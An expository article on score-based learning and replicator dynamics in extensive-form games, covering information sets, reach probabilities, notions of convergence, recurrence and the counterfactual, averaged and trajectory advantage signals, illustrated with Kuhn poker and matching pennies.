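# Replicator dynamics and score-based learning in extensive-form games: when they converge, and what counterfactual advantage does

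## Games on a tree: information sets, strategies and equilibrium

Score-based learning is a family of procedures for improving strategies in a game that is played repeatedly. Each player keeps a running total, or score, of how well each action has done and plays higher-scoring actions more often. Converting scores into probabilities with exponential weights gives the replicator dynamics, an equation that Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 to model how successful types spread through a population.

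Mathematicians know a good deal about these dynamics in games with one simultaneous move, such as rock-paper-scissors. Poker, auctions and negotiations are harder to analyze because players move several times, learn things between moves, and each know something the others don't. Game theorists model these as extensive-form games, which are games represented as trees.

### The tree and what the players can see

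Each node of a game tree is a point in the game, and each branch leaving a node is an action. Exactly one player acts at every node except the final ones, which have a payoff for each player. Game theorists treat dice rolls and card deals as the actions of a fictitious player, chance, who picks them with fixed and known probabilities. Many papers call nodes histories, since each node corresponds to one sequence of moves from the start.

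Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is the standard small example. Two players each put in one chip and get one private card from a deck of three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. The six possible deals are equally likely. Player 1 either checks (bets nothing) or bets one chip. After a bet, Player 2 either folds and loses the first chip or calls by matching the bet. After a check, Player 2 can check too, which ends the hand, or bet, and then Player 1 has to fold or call. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other if there was no bet, and two if there was.

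In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so the player has to act the same way at both nodes. A group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart is called an information set. Kuhn poker has twelve of them. Player 1 has one for each card at the opening move and one for each card after checking and facing a bet. Player 2 has one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet. *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games* (Farina, 2023) illustrates how much this grouping matters by changing who sees what. If the dealer showed Player 1 both cards, each of Player 1's information sets would contain a single node, and the game would be very different even though its moves and payoffs were the same.

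Nearly all of the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. On the tree, this means that for any two nodes in the same one of a player's information sets, the paths from the root contain the same sequence of that player's own actions. Otherwise, the player could tell the two nodes apart by remembering those actions.

### Two ways to randomise

A pure strategy picks one action at every information set a player has, including those that play may never reach. Player 1 in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions at each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies: the player draws one before the game starts and follows it throughout. A behaviour strategy gives a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set, and the player draws an action only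 when play arrives there. Player 1 needs six probabilities to specify a behaviour strategy and 63 to specify a mixed strategy. The number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*).

Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that gives every final node the same probability, whatever the other players do, and that the reverse also holds. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) gives the construction. The behaviour strategy's probability of an action at an information set is the total probability of the plans that make the player's earlier moves towards that information set and then choose the action, divided by the total probability of all plans that make those earlier moves. Where the divisor is zero, any distribution will do. The construction needs perfect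 recall because the player must have exactly one sequence of earlier moves leading to each information set.

Without perfect recall, the equivalence between mixed and behaviour strategies can fail. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses left or right again. A mixed strategy can put probability one half on "left, left" and one half on "right, right". No behaviour strategy can do this, because the player would have to randomise at each choice to get both outcomes, and would then sometimes play "left, right" too. Kuhn also proved the converse, that the equivalence holds only in games with perfect recall, although Foo and Schipper (2025) note in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks omit this half.

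So a learner in a game with perfect recall loses nothing by keeping one small distribution per information set, with one score for each action there. The drawback is that the probability of any outcome is a product of the probabilities of many separate choices.

### Reach probability

The reach probability of a node is the probability that play arrives there. To compute it, multiply the probabilities of all the actions on the path from the root. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, one can collect the factors that belong to player *i* in one group and the factors that belong to everybody else, chance included, in another. With π for the strategies of all the players together and *h* for a node, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, write this as

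$$\rho^{\pi}(h) = \rho^{\pi_i}(h)\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(h),$$

where the subscript −*i* stands for everyone except player *i*. The reach probability of an information set *I* is the sum over its nodes. Under perfect recall player *i* has made the same moves on the way to every node in the set, so player *i*'s factor is the same in every term and comes out of the sum:

$$\rho^{\pi}(I) = \rho^{\pi_i}(I)\sum_{h \in I}\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(h) = \rho^{\pi_i}(I)\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I).$$

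In Kuhn poker, the information set where Player 1 holds the Queen, has checked, and now faces a bet contains two nodes. Suppose Player 1 checks with the Queen half the time, and Player 2, after a check, always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack one time in three.

| Player 2's card | Chance | Player 2 bets | Everyone else's part | Player 1's own part | Reach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
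| Jack | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/2 | 1/36 |
| King | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Whole information set | | | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/9 |

Player 1 reaches this decision in one hand out of nine, and when that happens the opponent is three times as likely to hold the King as the Jack. That ratio depends only on the fourth column. If Player 1 always checked with the Queen, the reach probability would double to 2/9, but the ratio would stay at three to one. A player's own past choices affect how often a decision comes up, but not what the player should believe about the hidden cards once it does.

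### Values, equilibria and the distance to them

The value of a node for a player is the player's expected payoff if play continues from that node with everyone's current strategies. In the example, the node after a call is worth +2 to Player 1 against the Jack and −2 against the King. The King is three times as likely, so calling is worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as folding. Player 1 is indifferent between the two actions because Player 2 bluffs one time in three, which is the rate in Kuhn's solution of the game.

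A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved that every finite game has one in mixed strategies, and by Kuhn's theorem every finite extensive-form game with perfect recall has one in behaviour strategies. In Kuhn poker, Player 2 has a single equilibrium strategy, while Player 1 has infinitely many, which differ in how often Player 1 bluffs with the Jack.

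A Nash equilibrium can include bad choices at decisions that are never reached. In a small tree from Sakos, Player 1 chooses X or Y, and Player 2 sees the choice. Listing Player 1's payoff first, Player 2 can respond to X with A, which gives (3, 2), or B, which gives (0, 0), and to Y with C, which gives (1, 1), or D, which gives (2, 3). Suppose Player 1 plays Y, and Player 2 plans B after X and D after Y. This is a Nash equilibrium, because Player 1 would get 0 instead of 2 by switching to X, and Player 2 already gets 3, the highest payoff in the game. But if Player 1 did choose X, Player 2 would get 0 from B instead of 2 from A.

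A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such plans out. A subgame starts at a single node, includes everything after it, and does not cut through any information set. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, reached or not, so in Sakos's tree Player 2 must plan A and D, and Player 1 plays X. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965. He gave it its present name in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he also acknowledged that it does not remove every difficulty with unreached parts of a game. For example, in Kuhn poker every smaller subtree cuts through an information set, so the only subgame is the whole game, and subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium.

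Most of the convergence theorems concern two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can expect at least that much against any opponent. In Kuhn poker the value for Player 1 is −1/18 of a chip per hand, so acting first is a slight disadvantage.

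To measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, researchers compute what each player could gain by switching to a best response, the strategy that does best against the others' current play, and add up the gains. The sum is NashConv:

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \left( \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \right).$$

Here *V* is the value at the root of the tree. NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Suppose both players in Kuhn poker pick every action with probability one half. Player 1 then wins 1/8 of a chip per hand on average, and could win 1/2 with a best response, a gain of 3/8. Player 2 loses 1/8 and could win 5/12, a gain of 13/24. NashConv is the sum of these gains, 11/12, which is large for a game where a player can lose at most two chips per hand. Some papers call this sum exploitability, and others use that word for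 the sum divided by the number of players, so published figures can differ by a factor of two.

A best response takes a pass over the whole tree, and this is one reason why small games carry so much of the experimental work. For Kuhn poker, *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) lists 58 nodes, of which 30 are final. (That is the count when the dealer hands out the two cards one after the other; with a single chance move it would be 55.)

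Leduc poker is the next larger game. Finnegan Southey and colleagues introduced it for research in *Bayes' Bluff* (2005), and *Student of Games* (2021) gives the rules. The deck has six cards, three ranks in two suits. Each player antes one chip and gets one private card. There are two betting rounds with at most two raises each, and bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second. Between the rounds, the dealer turns over one public card. A player whose private card matches the public card's rank wins. Otherwise, the higher private card wins.

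Leduc poker has 9,457 nodes and 936 information sets. With at least two actions at each set, the two players together have more than 10²⁸¹ combinations of pure strategies, but a computer can easily store one action distribution per information set. According to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers favour the game because it is small enough for exact equilibrium computation but complex enough to separate good algorithms from bad ones. Flop hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em, is far larger, with about 1.5 billion information sets.

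### Three meanings of "converges"

A learning procedure produces a long sequence of strategies, and a claim that it converges to equilibrium can mean three different things.

The classical guarantee is average-iterate convergence, meaning convergence of the average of all strategies so far. In two-player zero-sum games, as Farina recounts, the average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria whenever each player's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the gap between what the player earned and what the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned.

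The average must weight each round's behaviour at an information set by the player's own probability of reaching it. Suppose Player 1, holding the Queen, checks and then calls in one round, and in the next always bets, with an unused plan to fold after checking. The plain average of the two plans is to call half the time. But a player who follows one of the two strategies at random always calls a bet after checking, because only the first strategy checks, and the weighted average gives the same result.

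The average of a sequence of strategies can be at equilibrium even when no strategy in the sequence is close to it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. A player who alternates between heads and tails has a fifty-fifty average, which is the equilibrium strategy, but an opponent who knows the player's strategy for a given round is certain to win that round.

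Best-iterate convergence means that at least one strategy reached during learning comes very close to equilibrium, but it does not identify which one. Finding that strategy requires measuring NashConv or something similar, which may take too much computation in a large game.

Last-iterate convergence is the strongest of the three: the current strategy itself approaches equilibrium and stays there. Its average then does so as well.

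These differences matter in practice because researchers have to store strategies for large games as the weights of a neural network, and averaging the weights of two networks does not average their strategies. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) describes the two usual workarounds. Some researchers keep many snapshots of the network and sample one at random, which takes a lot of storage. Others train a second network to imitate the average, which introduces additional error. Neither workaround is necessary if the procedure's current strategy converges.

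A score-based learner has to decide what to add to the score of an action at an information set. One option is how much better the action does than current play, on average, given that play has reached that information set. Another is the counterfactual advantage, which multiplies that average by everyone else's part of the reach probability (2/9 for Player 1's Queen in the example). Liu and colleagues explain that people would like to avoid the multiplication because the plain average is easy to estimate from sampled play, while the usual estimates of the counterfactual version can be so large that they destabilise a neural network. Most of the older guarantees nonetheless rest on the counterfactual version.

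The outcome of learning is also uncertain. Some procedures approach a Nash equilibrium of the game itself, and others settle at a regularised equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of a slightly altered game. The questions are therefore what a player should learn from at each information set and where that learning leads.

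## How accumulated scores produce the replicator dynamics in a one-move game

In a one-move game, each player has only one decision, so the score of an action can be the total payoff it would have earned so far.

### From scores to the replicator equation

Write $u_a$ for the expected payoff of action *a* against what the other players are currently doing, $s_a$ for the action's score, and $x_a$ for its probability. In continuous time, the score grows at the rate of the payoff, and the player converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

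$$\dot s_a = u_a, \qquad x_a = \frac{e^{s_a}}{\sum_b e^{s_b}}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log x_a = s_a - \log \sum_b e^{s_b}$. Now differentiate with respect to time. The first term on the right becomes $u_a$, and the second becomes $\sum_b x_b u_b$, which is the player's average payoff $\bar u$. The left side becomes $\dot x_a / x_a$, so

$$\dot x_a = x_a\,(u_a - \bar u).$$

This is the replicator equation. An action that earns more than the average gains probability, and it gains faster the more probability it already has.

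Taylor and Jonker derived the same equation from a biological model, as Sorin (2020) recounts in *Replicator dynamics*. They considered a large population of several types whose members meet in pairs, where each type's number of offspring depends on whom it meets. If the generations become shorter and shorter, the share of each type follows the equation above, with offspring in place of payoffs.

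The ratio of action $a$'s probability to action $b$'s is $e^{s_a - s_b}$, so only the differences between scores matter, and adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the probabilities. No action's probability reaches zero in finite time, because that would take an infinite score gap.

The discrete version goes by the names Hedge, exponential weights and multiplicative weights. After each round, the player multiplies every probability by an exponential of the payoff and rescales:

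$$x_a(t+1) = \frac{x_a(t)\,e^{\eta u_a(t)}}{\sum_b x_b(t)\,e^{\eta u_b(t)}}.$$

The step size η sets how strongly the player reacts to each round. As η shrinks, the path of Hedge approaches a path of the replicator dynamics.

### Follow the regularised leader

Softmax is one of many ways to turn scores into probabilities. Follow the regularised leader (FTRL) chooses the strategy that maximises the accumulated score minus a convex penalty *h*:

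$$x = \arg\max_{x'} \Big\{ \sum_a s_a x'_a - h(x') \Big\}.$$

Without the penalty, the player would put all probability on the action with the highest score. The penalty makes the player mix. If *h* is the negative entropy $\sum_a x_a \log x_a$, the player's strategy is the softmax of the scores, and FTRL in continuous time is the replicator dynamics. If *h* is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the strategy is the point of the strategy space closest to the score vector. With two actions, the first then has probability one half plus half the score gap (first minus second), cut off at 0 and 1, so an action whose score falls a full unit behind has probability zero until the gap narrows to less than one.

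FTRL is popular because it keeps regret low whatever the opponents do. For the replicator dynamics, this takes one line to prove. Integrate $\dot x_a / x_a = u_a - \bar u$ from time 0 to time *T*:

$$\int_0^T (u_a - \bar u)\,dt = \log \frac{x_a(T)}{x_a(0)} \le \log \frac{1}{x_a(0)}.$$

The left side is the player's regret for not having played *a* throughout. A player who starts with equal probabilities on *n* actions therefore never has total regret above log *n*. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves the general version, in which the bound is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the penalty. Hedge does worse because its steps are finite. Over *T* rounds with step size 1/√*T*, its total regret can grow like √*T*, although its regret per round still goes to zero.

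### Matching pennies goes round in circles

In matching pennies, let *x* be the probability that Player 1 shows heads and *y* the probability that Player 2 does. Player 1 wins one unit if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Heads then earns Player 1 an expected 2*y* − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2*y*. Player 2's payoffs have the opposite sign, so the replicator equation gives

$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

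Consider the product $H = x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$. The rate of change of its logarithm is

$$\frac{\dot x\,(1-2x)}{x(1-x)} + \frac{\dot y\,(1-2y)}{y(1-y)} = 2(2y-1)(1-2x) - 2(2x-1)(1-2y) = 0.$$

So *H* never changes. At the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 0.5, it equals 0.0625. If the players start at *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.5, it stays at 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04. Player 1 shows heads more than half the time, so Player 2 moves towards tails. Once *y* has dropped below 0.5, Player 1 moves towards tails too. The lowest value of *y* is 0.2, reached when *x* passes 0.5, and *y* is back at 0.5 when *x* reaches 0.2. The second half of the loop mirrors the first and returns play to its starting point.

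The players never get closer to equilibrium. NashConv in this game is |2*x* − 1| + |2*y* − 1|, which varies between 0.6 and about 0.89 along this orbit.

### Why the average still converges

The orbit's average over time is exactly the equilibrium. Player 1's score gap between heads and tails changes at the rate 2(2*y* − 1) and returns to its starting value after a full circle, so 2*y* − 1 averages zero over the circle and *y* averages one half. The same argument works for *x*. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) explains that the result depends on the orbit staying away from the boundary of the strategy space. The score gaps then stay bounded, so dividing them by the elapsed time gives average payoff differences that go to zero.

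Regret gives the result for every two-player zero-sum game. The players' payoffs cancel, so NashConv for the pair of average strategies is no more than the sum of the two regrets divided by the elapsed time. On the orbit above, the regrets never add up to more than about 1.66, so after 100 units of time the averages have a NashConv below 0.02. (Since each player has only one decision and always reaches it, the plain average over time will do here, without reach weights.)

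Josef Hofbauer, Sylvain Sorin and Yannick Viossat gave another explanation in 2009, which Sorin's survey sets out. In a two-player game, an action's score at time *T* is *T* times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy so far. When *T* is large, softmax puts nearly all its weight on the best actions against that average, so the current strategy is close to a best response. This pulls the player's own average toward that best response. The averages therefore approximately follow the best-reply dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play, in which each player always best-responds to the opponent's past average. In zero-sum games, fictitious play leads to equilibrium.

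In other games, low regret guarantees only that the long-run frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over combinations of actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) point out in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that such a distribution can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

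### Why discrete steps spiral outwards

When the two players' score gaps (heads minus tails) are plotted on a plane, strategies with the same value of *H* form a closed convex curve around the equilibrium. The continuous dynamics always move tangent to this curve, so they stay on it. Hedge takes finite steps, and each step follows the tangent in a straight line and ends outside the curve.

For example, from *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.5 with a step size of 0.5, *H* falls from 0.04 to 0.0366 after one round and 0.0334 after two. After eight rounds the players have gone half a circle and *H* is about 0.015. If *H* had stayed constant, player 1 would now be showing heads 20% of the time, but the figure is under 7%. Smaller steps slow the fall in *H* but don't reverse it.

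Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that Hedge does this generally in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, where every action has positive probability. They measured distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In matching pennies, it equals −½ log(16*H*). They bounded the divergence's growth from below by a nonnegative amount, which implies movement away from equilibrium, whereas earlier analyses had bounded it from above.

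The strategies end up near the boundary, where players put almost all their weight on a few actions. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), they keep fluctuating there, and in almost all zero-sum games they don't stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) covers players who update on randomly drawn actions instead of exact expected payoffs. If the game has a fully mixed equilibrium with rational probabilities, then once the strategies leave a closed region inside the boundary, the expected time until they return is infinite.

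Large steps can prevent convergence even where the continuous dynamics converge. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three discrete models that all become the replicator equation as the step shrinks. They used a congestion game with two choices, each of which gets worse as more people pick it. In this game, the replicator dynamics always converge to equilibrium, and so does the biological model of reproducing types, at any step size. A model in which people copy more successful neighbours can converge, become unstable or turn chaotic, depending on the equilibrium and the step. With Hedge, every equilibrium becomes unstable once the step is large enough, and chaos follows unless the gains from leaving the more crowded choice are equal on both sides.

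### Recurrence in zero-sum games

The circling in matching pennies is an instance of a general theorem. Mertikopoulos and colleagues consider any two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, played by two FTRL learners in continuous time. For almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The two players can even use different penalties. (Perolat and colleagues later extended recurrence to game trees.)

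The proof has two parts. First, consider a small cloud of possible starting scores and let the dynamics carry it along. The cloud may stretch and twist, but its volume never changes, because the payoffs of a player's actions depend on what the others do and not on the player's own scores. Second, there is a conserved quantity. For the replicator dynamics it is

$$G = -\sum_i \sum_a x^*_{i,a} \log x_{i,a},$$

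where $x^*$ is the fully mixed equilibrium and *i* runs over the players. In matching pennies this is −½ log *H*. It stays constant because a player who switched to the equilibrium strategy would earn exactly the value of the game against anything the opponent does, and in a zero-sum game the two players' differences from that value cancel out. Since *G* is constant, the score gaps can't run off to infinity. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system that preserves volume and stays in a bounded region keeps returning close to its starting point.

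If the game has no fully mixed equilibrium, *G* shrinks until the players almost never play the actions that no equilibrium uses. They then cycle among the remaining actions. So in a zero-sum game, the current strategies are guaranteed to converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

### Only strict equilibria attract

Flokas and colleagues used the same fact about volume to prove that, in games with any number of players and any payoffs, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under continuous-time FTRL. An equilibrium is strict if each player's action is the only best response to the others, so strict equilibria are always pure. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts nearby stays nearby and converges to it. The theorem assumes that at equilibrium every unused action does strictly worse than the ones in use, which is true in almost all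 games. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are always asymptotically stable under continuous-time FTRL.

A fully mixed equilibrium can't attract all nearby starting points. Near it, strategies and score gaps correspond one to one, so a set of starting points that converged to the equilibrium would have to shrink to zero volume in the space of score gaps, where the dynamics preserve volume. This argument doesn't rule out convergence to a pure equilibrium, because the score gaps can grow without bound. The set then moves off to infinity with its volume unchanged, while the corresponding strategies all approach the same corner. Equilibria in which some players mix and others don't are harder to analyze, since they also lie on the boundary. Flokas and colleagues handle them by restricting the game to the actions in use, where the equilibrium is fully mixed and the volume argument applies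 again.

*Survival of the strictest* (2021) contains a similar result for discrete FTRL with noise or limited information. In almost all games, with suitably small steps, an equilibrium is stable in the probabilistic sense if and only if it is strict. This holds even when players see only the payoff of the action they took.

### Uncoupled dynamics

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Every FTRL rule is uncoupled. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in all games, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium.

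One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from Player 2, Player 2 from Player 3, and Player 3 from Player 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play heads half the time. If Player 3's payoffs change slightly, Player 1 must play heads with a slightly different probability to keep Player 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at one half. A rule that finds equilibria in all such games must leave the players' probabilities unchanged at this new equilibrium. But Player 1's rule can't depend on Player 3's payoffs. So in the original game, too, Player 1's probability must stay constant when the other two are at one half, whatever Player 1's current probability near one half. Player 1's own probability therefore has no direct effect on its rate of change near the equilibrium, and by symmetry the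 same is true for the other players. The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium then has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They can't all have negative real parts, which the required kind of stability needs.

The theorem applies only to smooth, deterministic rules that remember nothing but the current strategies. It also doesn't rule out uncoupled rules that work in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled rules can reach equilibrium if they combine random experimentation with some memory. For example, remembering the last two rounds is enough to find a pure equilibrium with probability one, if there is one. Such rules search until they find an equilibrium instead of accumulating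 scores.

### Where replicator paths end

Replicator paths usually don't end at equilibria. Much of the recent work on where they go starts from the preference graph, which Biggar and Shames (2025) survey in *Preference graphs*. Its nodes are the pure profiles, the combinations of one action per player. An arrow joins two profiles that differ in only one player's action and points to the one that player prefers. In matching pennies, the four profiles form a cycle. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that can all reach each other along arrows and that no arrow leaves. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single member.

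An attractor is a region that nearby paths stay near and converge to, with no smaller part that has the same property. Biggar and Shames showed earlier that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a game has finitely many attractors. A zero-sum game has exactly one sink equilibrium and one attractor, which the graph determines. If the game has a fully mixed equilibrium, all the profiles can reach each other and the attractor is the whole strategy space, which is consistent with recurrence.

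Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras suggested in 2019 that attractors and sink equilibria might match one to one in every game. This would have been useful because sink equilibria can be computed quickly. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the suggestion with counterexamples that rely on what they call a local source. Suppose two players would each like to switch from a profile in a sink equilibrium, and either switch alone leads to another profile in it. The profile in which both have switched need not be in the sink equilibrium. Each arrow between profiles represents one player switching, but replicator players shift probability simultaneously, so a path can put weight on that outside profile and leave the sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou used this to build a two-player game with two sink equilibria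 and only one attractor. They also found that the match does hold in two-player games when the payoffs around a sink equilibrium satisfy a condition called pseudoconvexity.

*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) extended the analysis from the replicator dynamics to a broad class of FTRL rules. The pure profiles in any stable region must be closed under profitable deviations, meaning that no player can gain by leaving the set. Closure guarantees stability if the set consists of all combinations of some actions for each player, but not in general. In one of the paper's three-player games, players have no incentive to leave a set of profiles, yet paths that start arbitrarily close to the region it spans drift away. Stability can therefore depend on how much players prefer one action to another, as well as on which one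 they prefer. The paper also gives a payoff condition, resilience to aggregate deviations, that guarantees stability for any number of players.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamics. Jordan's game has such a cycle. From heads-heads-tails, only Player 1 wants to switch, which gives tails-heads-tails. Then only Player 3 wants to switch, then Player 2, then Player 1 again, and after six switches play returns to heads-heads-tails. The two remaining profiles, all heads and all tails, lead into the cycle. Paths that start near the cycle approach it, while the game's only Nash equilibrium, in the middle of the strategy space, is unstable.

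### Giving the scores more memory

Some researchers have tried to stabilise mixed equilibria by letting players remember more than a running total. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) studies uncoupled replicator dynamics in which each player has extra internal variables, for example to estimate the trend in payoffs. It cites earlier work that used this kind of anticipation to reach the equilibrium in Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

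In matching pennies, if each player adds a small multiple of a fading average of recent payoffs to the usual score, play spirals in toward the equilibrium instead of circling it. The extra term makes players react to changes a little earlier than they would using only their total scores.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any finite game that has an isolated fully mixed equilibrium and satisfies a technical regularity condition (which almost all games meet), some higher-order rule converges to the equilibrium from nearby starting points. But they construct pairs of games for which no single rule is stable at both mixed equilibria. Some mixed equilibria also require extra variables that are unstable on their own. This is a drawback because Toonsi and Shamma rely on the stability of these variables to ensure that a player facing constant payoffs ends up choosing the best action.

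*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, August 2026) works out what is possible when the extra variables must be stable. In its model, a single large population plays the game, and the score is the running total plus the output of a linear filter applied to the payoffs. The paper starts with contractive games, in which a shift of players towards some actions never makes those actions relatively more attractive. In these games, stability depends on whether the filter is passive. When a payoff oscillates at a steady rate, the output of a passive filter is never out of step with it by more than a quarter of a cycle. Earlier work had shown that a strictly passive filter makes an isolated fully mixed equilibrium locally stable in every contractive game. The paper proves a near converse, that for any filter that isn't passive, there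 is a contractive game with three actions whose equilibrium the filter makes unstable. Smoothing the payoffs twice in a row is enough to cause this instability.

Outside contractive games, some equilibria cannot be reached with any stable filter of this type. In one example with three actions, a third of the population plays each action at equilibrium. If 1% of the population moves from the second action to the first, the payoff of the first rises by 0.03 and that of the second falls by 0.03, so more people want to make the same move. With any stable filter of this type, the equation for small disturbances has a solution that grows. Abdelraouf and colleagues also found that scores that decay over time can give local stability in any smooth game, but the stable point is a regularised equilibrium, which is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

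## Three update signals at an information set: counterfactual, averaged and trajectory advantage

In a one-move game, a player can add each action's payoff to that action's score. In a game tree, an action's payoff depends on which node of the information set play has reached, and some information sets come up far more often than others. Researchers have used three signals to deal with this, which all compare an action with current play in the same way but weight the comparison differently.

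### Definitions and an example

Let $Q_i^\pi(h,a)$ be player *i*'s expected payoff if play is at node *h*, the player takes action *a* there, and everyone follows the strategies π afterwards. The value of *a* at an information set *I* is the average of this payoff over the nodes in the set, each weighted by how likely it is given that play has reached *I*:

$$Q_i^\pi(I,a) = \frac{\sum_{h\in I}\rho^{\pi}(h)\,Q_i^\pi(h,a)}{\rho^{\pi}(I)} = \frac{\sum_{h\in I}\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(h)\,Q_i^\pi(h,a)}{\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)}.$$

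The second form follows from perfect recall, because the player's own part of the reach probability cancels. The value of current play at *I* is $V_i^\pi(I) = \sum_a \pi_i(a\mid I)\,Q_i^\pi(I,a)$. The three signals are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{averaged advantage:}\quad & A_i(I,a) = Q_i^\pi(I,a) - V_i^\pi(I),\\
\text{counterfactual advantage:}\quad & A^{c}_i(I,a) = \rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)\,A_i(I,a),\\
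\text{trajectory advantage:}\quad & A^{tr}_i(I,a) = \rho^{\pi_i}(I)\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)\,A_i(I,a).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose an information set has two nodes, which opponents and chance reach with probabilities 0.02 and 0.08. Action *a* is worth 5 at the first node and −1 at the second, and action *b* is worth 0 at both. The player picks each action half the time, and the player's own earlier choices lead to this set with probability 0.5.

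Opponents and chance reach the set with probability 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.1, so given that play is there, the first node has probability 0.2 and the second has 0.8. Action *a* is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. Current play is worth half of that, 0.1, so the averaged advantage of *a* is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

| Signal | Multiplier | Action *a* | Action *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged advantage | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
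| Counterfactual advantage | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Trajectory advantage | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

In any single round, the three signals rank the actions in the same order if the multipliers are positive, but their sizes respond differently to changes in strategy. If the player starts to visit this set a tenth as often, the trajectory advantage of *a* falls to 0.0005 and the other two stay the same. If the opponents' choices halve the probability of each node, the averaged advantage stays at 0.1 and the other two halve.

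Some papers accumulate values instead of advantages. For example, Perolat and colleagues' version of FTRL for game trees computes its scores by summing $\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)\,Q_i^\pi(I,a)$ over time. This gives the same strategy, since the strategy depends only on the differences between scores.

A program that traverses the whole tree can compute the counterfactual advantage without any division. In the example, the weighted sum is 0.02 × 5 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.02 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so the weighted value of current play is 0.01 and the advantage of *a* is 0.01. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) notes that the normalising factor in the averaged values cancels against the weight, so there is no need to compute either. If the opponents never let play reach an information set, the counterfactual advantage there is zero, but the averaged advantage is zero divided by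 zero and needs a convention.

### Where the signals come from

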